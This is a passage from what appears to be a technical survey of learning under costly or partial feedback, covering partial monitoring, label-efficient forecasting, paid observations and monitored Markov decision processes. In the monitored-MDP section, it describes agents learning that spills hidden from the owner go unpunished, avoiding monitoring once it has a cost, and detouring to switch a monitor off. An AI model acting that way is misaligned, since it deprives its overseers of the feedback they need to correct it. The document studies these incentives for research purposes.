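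The value of deferring also depends on the expert's accuracy. If the user misclassifies 5% of emails and the agent knows this rate, the average loss from asking is $c + 0.05$, so the threshold for $c$ falls from 0.5 to 0.45.

Choosing between a cheap and an expensive language model is a current example of deferral. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which a weak model drafts an answer at negligible cost, and a router either sends that answer to the user or calls a strong model at a cost of 1. Sending a wrong answer has a loss above 1. The router learns whether the weak model was right only when it calls the strong one. If a wrong answer has a loss of 5, the router should call the strong model whenever the chance of an error is above 20%. This is apple tasting with different losses, so the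 game is easy. The setup assumes that the strong model is always correct, so the router learns to match it, including its mistakes.

### How much of a ranking people need to grade

In ranking problems, the value of human grades depends on the purpose of the ranking as well as on the number of grades. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (Zhang and Tewari, 2023) studies an agent that repeatedly ranks $m$ items, where people grade only the top $k$ as relevant or not. Zhang and Tewari classify the game for several measures of ranking quality.

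For measures that depend on the exact order, including the widely used discounted cumulative gain, the game is hard when $k$ is at most $m - 2$ and becomes easy only at $k = m - 1$. With ten items, grading eight of them gives the same rate as grading one. This is because, if nobody grades the last two positions, the agent can't learn which of the two items there should come first without moving one of them to a higher position, where it may not belong. If people grade the ninth position, the agent can learn about both items by swapping them.

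Precision@n counts the relevant items in the top $n$ places. With this measure, the game is easy even if people grade only one item per ranking. The order within the top $n$ doesn't affect the score, so the agent can put any of those items first and have it graded without lowering the score.

### One algorithm for every class

An agent can use the same method for every class. Information-directed sampling, introduced earlier as a remedy for the failures of optimism and Thompson sampling, achieves the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors in all games with finitely many actions. *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2020) proves this for games in which rewards and observations depend linearly on unknown parameters. The survey *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) extends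 the analysis to finite games with random outcomes.

In each round, the algorithm computes two numbers for every action $a$. The gap estimate $\hat\Delta(a)$ is the most that the action could plausibly lose compared with the best one. The information gain $I(a)$ measures how much its signal would reduce the agent's uncertainty. The agent then draws its action from the distribution $\mu$ that minimises

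$$\Psi(\mu) = \frac{\left(\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\,\hat\Delta(a)\right)^2}{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\, I(a)}.$$

This distribution never needs more than two actions.

In the spam game at $c = 0.6$, suppose the agent is confident that $p$ lies between 0.425 and 0.525. Guessing "spam" looks best, with a gap estimate of $\delta = 0.525 - 0.475 = 0.05$. Asking has a gap estimate of $g = 0.6 - 0.425 = 0.175$. A guess gives no information, so the agent has to mix it with asking. The ratio is smallest when the agent asks with probability $\delta/(g - \delta)$, which is 40% here. If the range later narrows to between 0.485 and 0.505, this probability falls to about 10%. Once the range no longer includes 0.5, $\delta$ is zero and the agent stops asking.

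The ratio also explains the two rates. Kirschner and colleagues show that regret is at most about the square root of the sum of the ratios, multiplied by a factor that grows logarithmically with $T$. In easy games the ratio stays bounded, so regret is of order $\sqrt T$. In hard games it can grow like $1/\delta$, because the agent must play an action with a large loss even when the remaining doubt is small. Rounds in which $\delta$ is below some level $\eta$ contribute at most about $T\eta$, and the other rounds contribute about $\sqrt{T/\eta}$. Both terms equal $T^{2/3}$ when $\eta = T^{-1/3}$.

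The linear version also makes larger problems practical. A bandit with 50 arms and rewards of 0 or 1 has $2^{50}$ outcomes when written as a finite game, so each table has about $10^{15}$ columns. The linear version needs only 50 parameters.

### What the four classes leave out

The classification describes worst cases, and a hard game can be much easier in practice. In the spam game at $c = 0.6$, the only difficulty is at $p = 1/2$. If 80% of emails are spam, a few questions are enough to find the best action. *An adaptive algorithm for finite stochastic partial monitoring* (Bartók, Zolghadr and Szepesvári, 2012) gives an algorithm whose regret in a hard game grows as $\sqrt T$ if the outcome frequencies stay away from the borders that make the game hard. The agent doesn't need to know in advance that they will.

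Near such a border, the algorithm limits how often the agent can take an action just for information. At $p = 1/2$ exactly, both guesses are equally good, so an agent without this limit would never find a better one. It would keep asking, and its regret would grow linearly with $T$. The stopping width in Worth-it-Width prevents the same mistake in active bandits.

The classes also describe only how regret grows with $T$. Lattimore and Szepesvári warn that the constant factor varies between games and is poorly understood. For example, an agent that sees the losses of all $K$ actions in every round has regret of order $\sqrt{T\log K}$, while a bandit agent has regret of order $\sqrt{TK}$. Both games are in the easy class, but with 1,000 actions the bandit bound is about 12 times the full-information bound.

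*Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi, 2025) makes part of this constant explicit for adversarial games. Its efficient algorithm achieves the standard rates in both easy and hard games, multiplied by a factor that depends on how closely the signals align with the loss differences the agent must estimate.

One of their examples is a bandit whose signal is $\varepsilon$ times the chosen arm's loss plus $1-\varepsilon$ times the average loss of all the arms. The game is easy for every positive $\varepsilon$, since the agent can estimate the difference between two arms' losses by subtracting their signals and dividing by $\varepsilon$. But at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a loss difference of 0.1 makes the signals differ by only 0.001. If the signals were as noisy as in an ordinary bandit, the agent would need about 10,000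 times as many observations to detect the difference.

Four classes are enough only because the games are finite or linear. Di Gennaro and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Lattimore that, for every $p$ between 1/2 and 1, some game with infinitely many outcomes has regret that grows as $T^p$.

Adding contexts to a game doesn't change its class. Balagopalan and colleagues explain that a game without contexts is a special case of one with contexts, so the lower bounds still apply, and that an existing algorithm matches them. But that algorithm has to solve a difficult optimisation problem in every round. Their methods avoid this by estimating the outcome probabilities with regression and then using simple exploration rules, while keeping the best rate in both easy and hard games. The methods assume that the family of regression models includes the true probabilities. In tests on a synthetic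 label-request game and on language model routing, the method for easy games did better than earlier algorithms.

Finally, the classification treats the query cost $c$ as a constant, so unlike the earlier bandit results, it doesn't show how regret changes with $c$. An active bandit is classified as hard at both $c = 0.001$ and $c = 100$, although the agent should query far more often at the lower cost. Krueger and colleagues note that partial monitoring algorithms aim for the slowest growth of regret in $T$ and ignore the size of the query cost.

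Regret in the spam game also changes less abruptly at $c = 1/2$ than the switch from easy to hard suggests. At $c = 0.505$ the game is hard, but each question adds only 0.005 more to regret than at $c = 1/2$. With 10,000 emails, the hardest $\varepsilon$ is about 0.01, so the extra 0.005 per question leaves the regret close to that of an easy game. The slower rate appears only at much longer horizons.

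## Label-efficient prediction and paid observations against an adversary

The earlier plan of making every query first and then committing to one arm fails if rewards can change arbitrarily, because early observations may not predict later rewards. The agent can still learn from few queries, and its worst-case regret grows at the same rate, but it must spread the queries over the whole run and choose the rounds at random.

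### Prediction with expert advice

Prediction with expert advice is a model of learning that makes no assumption about where losses come from. In each round the agent follows one of $N$ experts, which can be human forecasters, computer programs or fixed actions. An imaginary adversary, who knows the agent's algorithm but can't foresee its random choices, gives every expert a loss between 0 and 1. The agent incurs the loss of the expert it followed, then sees the losses of all $N$ experts, whereas a bandit agent sees only the loss it incurred. A guarantee against this adversary holds for every sequence of losses.

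Regret here is the agent's total loss minus that of the single expert with the lowest total loss over the whole run. Suppose expert A loses nothing in the first 5,000 rounds and 1 in each of the next 5,000, while expert B does the reverse. Both lose 5,000 in total, so an agent that also loses 5,000 has no regret, even though switching from A to B after round 5,000 would have avoided every loss.

Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction*, analyse a variant that Helmbold and Panizza proposed. The agent sees no losses unless it queries, and it can make at most $m$ queries in $T$ rounds. A query reveals the round's outcome, or label, and the agent can then work out every expert's loss. For example, if ten spam filters judge an email and the user reports that it was spam, the agent learns which filters were wrong.

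### Why the agent has to query at random

Suppose there are two experts, A and B, and 10,000 rounds, and the agent queries in every tenth round. The adversary can give both experts a loss of 0 in the 1,000 queried rounds. In each of the other 9,000, it gives one expert a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0, and the expert with the loss of 1 is either always A or always B. The agent sees the same thing in both cases, so its expected losses in the two cases add up to 9,000. The better expert has a total loss of 0 in either case, so the agent's expected regret is at least 4,500 in one of them.

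This argument works against any schedule that the agent fixes in advance, including one with all the queries at the start. It also works against a fixed rule that uses past observations to decide when to query, because the adversary can apply the same rule and predict when the agent will query.

Random querying removes this weakness. *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, the 2006 textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, shows that flipping a biased coin to decide when to query is enough. If the agent queries with probability 0.1 in each round, the adversary can't confine the large losses to rounds the agent won't observe. If an expert has a loss of 1 in each of 9,000 rounds, the agent will observe about 900 of those losses.

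The adversary may know every past coin flip, but it must set each round's losses before the agent flips that round's coin. Otherwise it could again show misleading losses only in the rounds the agent observes.

### The label-efficient forecaster

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues analyse an algorithm that gives each expert $i$ a weight $w_i$, which starts at 1. In each round the agent takes these steps.

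1. It follows expert $i$ with probability $p_i = w_i / \sum_j w_j$.
2. It flips a coin that lands heads with probability $\varepsilon = m/T$.
3. On heads, it queries and estimates each expert's loss as $\tilde\ell_i = \ell_i/\varepsilon$. On tails, it sets every $\tilde\ell_i$ to 0.
4. It multiplies each weight $w_i$ by $e^{-\eta \tilde\ell_i}$, where $\eta$ is a learning rate.

Step 3 is an inverse-probability estimator. If an expert's loss is 0.6 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the estimate is 6 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.6. Similarly, a surveyor who questions one household in ten might count each answer ten times.

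Because $\varepsilon$ is the same in every round here, dividing by it only rescales the learning rate. When the query probability varies, the division keeps rounds in which the agent was more likely to query from getting too much weight.

### Where the bound comes from

The proof in *Prediction Learning and Games* tracks $W_t$, the total weight of the experts after round $t$, starting from $W_0 = N$.

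1. The final total is at least the weight of any single expert $i$, which is $e^{-\eta \tilde L_i}$, where $\tilde L_i$ is the sum of that expert's estimated losses. Therefore $\ln(W_T/W_0) \ge -\eta \tilde L_i - \ln N$.
2. In each round, the total is multiplied by $\sum_i p_i e^{-\eta\tilde\ell_i}$. Since $e^{-x} \le 1 - x + x^2/2$ for $x \ge 0$ and $\ln(1+x) \le x$, the logarithm of the total changes by at most $-\eta\sum_i p_i\tilde\ell_i + \tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_i p_i\tilde\ell_i^2$.
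3. No estimated loss exceeds $1/\varepsilon$, so $\tilde\ell_i^2 \le \tilde\ell_i/\varepsilon$.
4. Adding up the rounds and combining the two inequalities bounds the gap between the agent's estimated loss and that of expert $i$. The estimates are correct on average and the agent's true loss is at most $T$, so taking expectations gives

$$\text{Regret} \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{2\varepsilon}.$$

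The first term reflects the agent's initial ignorance of which expert is best, and a low learning rate makes it larger. The second comes from the noise in the estimates, which grows as queries become rarer. With $\varepsilon = m/T$, the two terms are equal when $\eta = \sqrt{2m\ln N}/T$, and the bound becomes

$$\text{Regret} \le T\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{m}}.$$

With 10,000 rounds, ten experts and 1,000 queries, the bound is about 679, compared with about 215 when the agent sees the losses in every round. Going without 90% of the labels raises the bound by a factor of only $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2.

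The bound on regret per round depends on the number of labels, not the number of rounds. With 1,000 labels, it is 0.068 whether the run lasts 10,000 rounds or 10 million, provided that the agent knows this length in advance and spreads its queries over the whole run. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* shows that regret per round can tend to zero even when the number of queries grows only slightly faster than $\log T \log\log T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds.

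The forecaster makes $m$ queries on average, so it can exceed a strict cap. The textbook also gives a version that queries slightly less often and stays within the cap with high probability. To stay within a cap of 1,000 with 95% probability, the forecaster aims for an average of about 906 queries. At this horizon, the regret bound for a single run at the same 95% level is about 5,900, more than eight times the bound on average regret.

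### How close this is to the best possible

For two experts, the textbook proves that any agent with at most $m$ labels has regret of at least $0.14\,T/\sqrt m$ on some sequence. The proof uses outcomes that are 1 with probability either $1/2 + \theta$ or $1/2 - \theta$, where $\theta = 1/(4\sqrt m)$. After $m$ labels, an agent still has at least a 28% chance of favouring the less likely outcome, which loses $2\theta$ per round on average. With 1,000 labels and 10,000 rounds, the lower bound is about 44, while the upper bound for two experts is 372. A similar proof for more experts gives a lower bound of order $T\sqrt{\ln N/m}$, so no algorithm can improve the forecaster's rate.

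The difficult sequences in this proof come from a fixed distribution, so protecting against an adversary raises worst-case regret by at most a constant factor. However, the forecaster wastes queries on easy problems because it keeps querying at the same rate even when one expert is obviously the best.

The regret falls when the best expert makes few mistakes. If that expert has zero loss, the bound improves to order $T\ln(NT)/m$, which is about 115 in the example with ten experts and 1,000 labels.

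Agents can also do better if the answer to a query arrives before they act. In *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024), the agent has $k$ queries, each of which reveals the best action for the current round. The agent sees losses only in the rounds it queries. Its regret is at most twice the smaller of $T\sqrt{2\ln N/k}$ and $T^2\ln N/k^2$. In the same example, the two expressions are 679 and 230 with 1,000 queries, and 480 and 58 with 2,000. The second falls much faster because the agent does at least as well as the best single expert in each queried round, and sometimes better, which offsets its losses in other rounds. As in the spam game with deferral, the agent benefits more when the overseer chooses the action than when the overseer grades it afterwards.

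### Turning a budget into a price

Suppose the agent pays $c$ for each label instead of having a budget. Its total regret is at most $cm + T\sqrt{2\ln N/m}$. Setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives

$$m^* = \left(\frac{T^2\ln N}{2c^2}\right)^{1/3}, \qquad \text{Regret}(m^*) = 3cm^* \approx 2.4\,(c\ln N)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

This bound has the same dependence on $c$ and $T$ as the regret of a bandit agent that pays to see its rewards, and it matches the rate for hard games in the classification theorem. With ten experts, 10,000 rounds and $c = 1$, the agent should make about 487 queries, which gives a bound of about 1,459. It spreads these queries over the whole run by choosing at random in each round, with a 4.9% chance of querying.

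Reversing this calculation shows that a budget of $m$ is the best choice when the price equals the lost reward divided by $2m$. The table uses ten experts and 10,000 rounds.

| Labels | Bound on lost reward | Price at which this number is best |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,146 | 10.7 |
| 487 | 973 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 679 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 215 | 0.011 |

An overseer who can supply 1,000 labels should therefore look for more if another one costs less than 0.34, in the same units as the losses. These values come from an upper bound on regret, so an extra label is usually worth less on an easier problem, where the agent's regret is below the bound.

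### Paying to see any arm

In a bandit, someone usually has to evaluate each arm separately. *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* (2014), the paper by Seldin and colleagues mentioned at the start, studies an agent that plays one of $K$ arms against an adversary and can then observe any number of arms, at a price of $c$ each. Its algorithm has a worst-case regret of order

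$$(cK\ln K)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3} + \sqrt{T\ln K}.$$

The paper also proves lower bounds that match this apart from logarithmic factors.

The label-efficient forecaster explains both terms. If the agent observes all $K$ arms whenever its coin lands heads, each such round costs $cK$ and reveals every loss. Replacing $c$ by $cK$ in the earlier formula gives the first term. With ten arms, 10,000 rounds and $c = 1$, the agent observes in about 105 rounds, makes about 1,050 observations and has a regret of at most about 3,140. The second term dominates when $c$ is so small that the best number of rounds to observe in exceeds $T$, which in this example means $c$ below about 0.001. The agent then observes everything, and only the ordinary regret with full information remains.

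The same paper considers an agent that asks $M$ of the $N$ experts in every round, and gives it a regret of order $\sqrt{(N/M)\,T\ln N}$. *Advice-Efficient Prediction with Expert Advice* (2013) had already achieved this rate. With ten experts, 10,000 rounds and $M = 1$, the rate is about 480, the same as with 1,000 labels. Both agents see 10,000 individual losses, the first one per round and the second ten at a time in 1,000 rounds. If $n$ is the number of individual losses seen, both rates equal $T\sqrt{N\ln N/n}$. Up to constants, an overseer therefore gets the same regret rate by spreading evaluations over the whole run as by judging every option in a few random rounds.

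### What changes when the agent sees only its own arm

Baudry and colleagues point out that an agent in this model chooses which arms to observe separately from the arm it plays. It can therefore observe a bad arm at a cost of only $c$, without also losing reward by playing it.

When the query price $c$ is high, restricting the agent to querying the arm it plays makes little difference to the bound. Suppose the agent flips a coin, and on heads plays a random arm and queries it. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so each query costs at most $c + 1$ in total, and the earlier bound holds with $c + 1$ in place of $c$. This raises the bound by at most 26% at $c = 1$ and by less than 1% at $c = 50$.

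The difference can be large at low prices. When $c = 0$, it is the difference described earlier between seeing the losses of all the arms and seeing only one. With ten arms and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is 215 for an agent that can observe every arm. For an agent that sees only the loss of the arm it plays, the bound is 447, by a result of Lattimore and Szepesvári.

Letting the learner observe any arm also requires someone who can judge an action that nobody took. A reviewer can often do this for several drafts of a letter, but a doctor can't see how a patient would have responded to the other treatment.

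### Losses that vary little

Few real environments change as much as an adversary could make them. In *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning*, Mitra and Gopalan (2019) use the quadratic variation $Q^*$ to measure how much losses change. $Q^*$ is the sum over all rounds of the squared difference between the best expert's loss and that expert's average loss. It is at most $T$ and can be far smaller.

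Their algorithm guesses each loss from an average of past observations, then corrects the guess when it queries. If $g$ is the guess, the estimate is $g + (\ell - g)/\varepsilon$ after a query and $g$ otherwise. For a true loss of 0.6, a guess of 0.55 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the estimate is 1.05 or 0.55. Without the guess, it would be 6 or 0. Both estimators have a mean of 0.6, but the guess reduces the standard deviation from 1.8 to 0.15.

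With $m$ labels, the regret is of order $\sqrt{Q^*T\ln N/m}$, so $Q^*$ replaces one factor of $T$ under the root. In an example from Mitra and Gopalan, $Q^*$ and $m$ are both about $\sqrt T$. Ignoring logarithms, the standard forecaster's regret is then of order $T^{3/4}$, while their forecaster's is of order $\sqrt T$. For 10,000 rounds and 100 labels, these orders are 1,000 and 100.

Those figures omit constants that matter a great deal here. The formula holds only when $(m/T)\,Q^*$ is at least $1458\,N^2\ln(NT)$, and in the example this product is only 1. The more general bound still grows as $\sqrt T$ up to a logarithm, but with a factor of at least $162N$. For two experts, it falls below the maximum possible loss only after more than 30 million rounds. A second algorithm does not need the condition on $(m/T)\,Q^*$, but its regret depends on the variation of all the experts together.

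When the agent pays for information instead of having a budget, Mitra and Gopalan obtain a regret of order $(Q^*T)^{1/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, for games in which one costly action reveals every loss. This bound is the usual $T^{2/3}$ when $Q^*$ is as large as $T$, and falls to $\sqrt T$ when $Q^*$ is about $\sqrt T$.

### Random or adversarial, without knowing which

When rewards come from fixed distributions, the agent can stop paying for observations once it has identified the best arm, but against an adversary it can never safely stop. Algorithms with "best of both worlds" guarantees, which cover both cases, adjust their querying based on past observations.

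*Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, by Castro, Hellström and van Erven, does this for experts who predict a sequence of zeros and ones. When all the experts agree, a label gives each the same loss, so the agent learns nothing about which is best. The algorithm therefore queries more when the experts disagree. If one expert is better than the rest by an average gap of $\Delta$, the algorithm needs roughly $\sqrt T/\Delta^2$ labels, ignoring constants. For a gap of 0.2, that is about 2,500 labels in 10,000 rounds. In the worst case it still makes enough queries for optimal regret, which by the lower bound given earlier can mean labelling a constant fraction of all rounds.

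For bandits with paid observations, Tsuchiya and Ito (2024), in *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning*, give an algorithm that matches the adversarial rate of Seldin and colleagues. When losses come from fixed distributions, its regret is of order

$$\frac{\max\{c,1\}\,K\ln K\,\ln T}{\Delta_{\min}^2},$$

where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap. With ten arms, 10,000 rounds, $c = 1$ and a gap of 0.5, this is about 850, compared with about 1,470 for the adversarial rate, ignoring constants in both. With a gap of 0.1, it becomes the smaller of the two only after about a million rounds.

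The algorithm chooses its probabilities by Follow-the-Regularized-Leader, a generalisation of exponential weights. It minimises the estimated total loss plus a penalty for concentrating on a few arms, and a number $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the penalty. Regret then has three parts in each round:

$$\frac{z_t}{\beta_t\gamma_t} + (\beta_t - \beta_{t-1})\,h_t + \gamma_t.$$

Here $\gamma_t$ is the expected spending on observations, $h_t$ measures how spread out the probabilities are, and $z_t$ measures how much noisy estimates could disturb them. Setting $\gamma_t$ to about $\sqrt{z_t/\beta_t}$ makes the first and third parts equal, and the algorithm then raises $\beta_t$ until the middle part matches them. As the probabilities concentrate on one arm, $z_t$ shrinks and so does the spending. If the adversary later makes that arm worse, the probabilities spread out again and the agent pays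 for more observations. Tsuchiya and Ito add a small minimum to $\gamma_t$ so that the inverse-probability estimates don't become too large.

Baudry and colleagues extend this approach to linear contextual bandits with two algorithms. One uses a single observation probability for all arms and contexts, and the other uses a separate probability for each combination of arm and context. Both also cover an intermediate case in which losses come from fixed distributions but an adversary can alter them by a limited total amount. For the second algorithm, the regret bound rises in proportion to that amount. The proofs assume that the agent knows exactly how often each context occurs, so the guarantees don't cover an agent that estimates those frequencies from data. Baudry and colleagues warn that even small uncontrolled errors could break the argument.

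## When the chance to see a reward depends on the agent's situation

In the models covered so far, an agent can always see its reward if it accepts the cost. Human supervision is rarely that dependable. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a household robot that learns from its owner's reactions and from sensors around the home. When the owner is out and no sensor covers the room, the robot can't get feedback, whatever cost it accepts. It may have to switch on a sensor first or leave an unfamiliar chore until the owner is back, and some actions may never receive feedback.

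Krueger and colleagues suggested letting the observation cost vary with the situation, which would capture part of this dependence. But the agent would still need a model of how its actions change the situation.

### The monitored MDP

A monitored MDP has two parts, an environment and a monitor. The environment is an ordinary MDP with a state $s^E$, an action $a^E$ and a reward $r^E$. The monitor determines whether the agent sees that reward, and has its own state $s^M$, action $a^M$ and reward $r^M$. For the household robot, the monitor's state could record whether the owner is home and which sensors are on.

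1. The agent sees both states and chooses both actions.
2. The environment produces $r^E$, which counts towards the agent's total.
3. Instead of $r^E$, the agent receives $\hat r^E = f(r^E, s^M, a^M)$. The monitor function $f$, which can be random, returns either a number or the symbol $\bot$ for "unobserved".
4. The agent also receives the monitor reward $r^M$, which it always sees. This is usually a cost, but it can be positive.
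5. Both states change. The monitor's next state can depend on what the agent did in the environment, such as walking into a room with a camera.

The agent tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\left(r^E_t + r^M_t\right)\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value.

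Active reinforcement learning is a special case with a single monitor state and two monitor actions, ASK and do nothing. ASK returns the true reward and gives a monitor reward of $-c$, while doing nothing returns $\bot$ and gives a monitor reward of 0. The sum $r^E_t + r^M_t$ is $r_t - i_t c$, as in the original definition, but the horizon is now infinite and rewards are discounted.

The monitor affects what the agent sees but never changes $r^E$. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, the spill is as bad as one the owner watches. Parisi and colleagues compare this with an ordinary MDP in which the owner comes home later and penalises the robot for a wet floor. There, the robot has to work out which of many earlier actions caused the penalty. If the water dries first, or the robot spills it only where the owner won't look, there is no penalty, so the robot can learn that hidden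 spills are acceptable.

Even with the two parts separated, if monitoring has a cost, the best policy is to avoid it once the agent knows how to behave. A designer who wants the monitor to stay on has to build an incentive for that into $r^M$.

Some researchers also use "active reinforcement learning" for problems where observing the state has a cost, but these differ from problems where observing the reward has a cost. An agent that can't see its reward still knows its state and can explore, whereas one that can't see its state may not know which action suits its position. If the state changes, the agent may also have to keep observing it. Suppose a machine breaks down with a probability of 10% each day. Even if an inspection finds it working, the chance that it runs for another 30 days without a breakdown is only about 4%, so the agent has to keep inspecting it. The loss from a breakdown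 stays the same, so the agent can learn it from a few observations and then stop observing the reward. A problem can involve uncertainty about both the state and the reward.

### Acting now to see rewards later

In one of the test problems of Parisi and colleagues, the agent moves around a 3×3 grid and turns the monitor on or off by pressing a button in one of the cells, instead of using an ASK action. While the monitor is on, the agent sees its rewards and receives a penalty of 0.2 per step.

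When an agent must press a button or fetch a sensor before it can see rewards, the average cost of an observation depends on how many it makes. Suppose that fetching a sensor takes five steps, at a cost of 0.1 reward per step, and that each use costs another 0.2. One observation then costs 0.7, but ten cost 2.5, or 0.25 each. Fetching the sensor may therefore be worthwhile for ten observations even if it isn't for one.

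The best time to observe the reward also depends on the monitor. A household robot may do better to stick to familiar chores while the owner is out and wait to try new ones until the owner is home.

### What the agent should learn from an unseen reward

An agent that treats $\bot$ as a number can badly misjudge its rewards. Parisi and colleagues give an example with three places, A, B and C. A round trip between B and C gives rewards of 1 and −1, and one between A and B gives 2 and −10. The agent can ask to see any reward at no cost. If it counts unseen rewards as 0 and asks only on the step that gives 2, the trip between A and B appears to earn 2 when it loses 8.

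The experiments compared five ways of handling $\bot$ on three versions of the 3×3 grid. The goal gives a reward of 1. In the Simple version, asking to see a reward costs 0.2. The Penalty version adds cells that give −10, and the Button version replaces asking with the button. Each method reached the same policy in all 100 of its runs of 10,000 steps. The table shows whether that policy was the best one.

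| Treatment of an unseen reward | Simple | Penalty | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as 0 | no | no | no |
| Skip the update | no | no | no |
| Estimate environment and monitor rewards separately, then add them | yes | yes | no |
| Same, but choose the environment action first | yes | yes | no |
| Predict it from past observations | yes | yes | yes |

The agent that counted unseen rewards as 0 asked only when it was about to receive a positive reward, and it walked through penalty cells without asking. The agent that skipped updates when the reward was unseen learned only from steps it had asked about, so it asked on every step. In the Button version, this second agent moved at random whenever the monitor was off.

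The two methods with separate estimates failed only with the button. For the agent that added the estimates, in the top-left cell with the monitor on, one estimate was highest for the safe route and the other for crossing the penalty cells to end the episode sooner, but their sum was highest for walking into a wall. The agent that chose its environment action first never made a detour to switch the monitor off.

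The successful method keeps a reward model, a table $\hat R(s^E, a^E)$ with the average reward the agent has seen for each environment state and action. It then runs Q-learning with the predicted reward:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\hat R(s^E,a^E) + r^M + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

Here $s$ and $a$ combine the environment and monitor parts, $s'$ is the next state, and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. Since $\hat R$ doesn't depend on the monitor, a penalty the agent sees once with the monitor on also lowers its estimate for the same action with the monitor off. When the rewards were noisy, an agent that always saw them still learned up to twice as fast as this one.

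### When the agent can learn the best policy

A best policy always exists, but the agent may be unable to identify it. Parisi and colleagues prove that Q-learning with a reward model finds it in a finite problem if three conditions hold:

- The agent can get from any combination of environment and monitor states to any other.
- Every environment reward is visible in at least some situation that the agent can return to.
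- The monitor is truthful, so that it shows either the true reward or $\bot$.

The agent must also keep trying every action in every state indefinitely, while acting greedily more and more of the time. These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. Truthfulness matters in the three-place example because a monitor that clips every reward to the range from −1 to 1 makes the trip between A and B appear to earn 0, the same as the trip between B and C.

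A monitored MDP is solvable if at least one policy is optimal for every reward function consistent with what the agent could ever observe. If the monitor never shows a reward, the problem is hopeless, like the spam game without the option to ask.

Kazemipour and colleagues use a stricter definition, which counts a problem as unsolvable if there is any reward the agent can never see. The two definitions can give different results when an action is unavoidable. In Late Fork, for example, the agent could find the best policy without ever seeing the rewards before the fork, because every policy collects them.

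For unsolvable problems, Kazemipour and colleagues set a more modest target called the minimax-optimal policy. The agent assumes that every reward it can never see has the lowest possible value, then acts optimally under that assumption. Suppose one path leads to gold worth 0.1, and another leads to an unseen reward that is either treasure worth 1 or a snake worth −10. The minimax-optimal policy takes the gold. This loses 0.9 if the second path holds treasure, but taking the second path would lose 10.1 if it holds the snake.

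This rule ignores how likely the bad outcome is. An agent 99% sure of the treasure would expect to earn 0.89 from the second path but would still take the gold. The rule also needs a sensible lower limit on rewards, because a very low one makes every unseen action look dangerous.

### Exploring without relying on rewards

The reward model is accurate only if the agent keeps observing rewards. Optimistic exploration doesn't ensure this, as the earlier example of the corridor with the button showed. *Beyond Optimism: Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) therefore separates exploring from exploiting. At every step, its agent does the following.

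1. It finds the state-action pair it has visited least often, counting the environment and monitor parts together, and makes this pair its goal. A fixed order breaks ties, so the agent doesn't keep changing its mind on the way.
2. It computes $\beta_t = \log t / N_t(\text{goal})$, where $N_t$ is the number of visits so far.
3. If $\beta_t$ is above a threshold $\bar\beta$, it takes a step towards the goal. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value.

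The agent uses a successor function to find its way to a goal. For each goal pair, this function estimates how often the agent will visit that pair, with later visits discounted. The agent learns the function by Q-learning, with an artificial reward of 1 for visiting the pair and 0 otherwise. The agent can always see this reward, so it can learn to reach the button even if it has never seen a coin's value.

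The share of steps spent exploring falls towards zero. For example, a grid with 36 cells, five movement actions and the choice of whether to ask has 360 pairs. With a threshold of 0.1, the agent needs about 138 visits to each pair after a million steps, or about 50,000 visits in total. That is 5% of the run, plus the steps spent travelling. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling prove that, under the three conditions above, the agent eventually acts greedily almost all the time and converges to the best policy.

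The drawback of this guarantee is that the method has to explore all 360 pairs equally. Half of them involve not asking, so visiting them reveals no environment reward. The agent also returns to unavoidable actions as often as to useful ones. The method needs a separate successor function for every pair, which here means about 130,000 table entries.

They tested the method on small grids where a large coin gives 1 and nearby small coins give 0.1, and on River Swim, a line of states where a current pushes the agent back from the large reward. Each problem had a version with visible rewards and five versions with a monitor:

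- a random monitor that hides half of the nonzero rewards,
- an ASK action that costs 0.2,
- a button that turns on monitoring at 0.2 per step,
- four experts, of whom only one, chosen at random, is available at each step,
- a monitor that shows rewards only after a correct sequence of costly actions.

The baselines, which all used a reward model, were Q-learning with optimistic starting values, purely random exploration, and three kinds of bonus for rarely tried actions. Over 100 runs per setting, the new method was the only one to find the best policy in the vast majority of runs on every problem. Optimistic starting values worked very well in deterministic grids with visible rewards but failed even when the monitor only hid rewards at random.

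These scores measure the policy the agent had learned at each point in training, run without exploration. They leave out the observation costs it incurred while learning, so they don't show whether it used its observations well. Those costs can be large. In a 6×6 grid, the shortest route to the large coin takes 11 actions, so asking to see the reward at every step costs 2.2 in total, more than the coin's reward of 1.

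### Learning how the monitor works

Kazemipour and colleagues used this method as their baseline. Their algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, builds a model of the environment and the monitor and plans with it. It keeps separate counts for each part of the problem and increases the count for an environment reward only when the agent sees that reward. The agent can therefore learn a reward once and use it in every monitor state.

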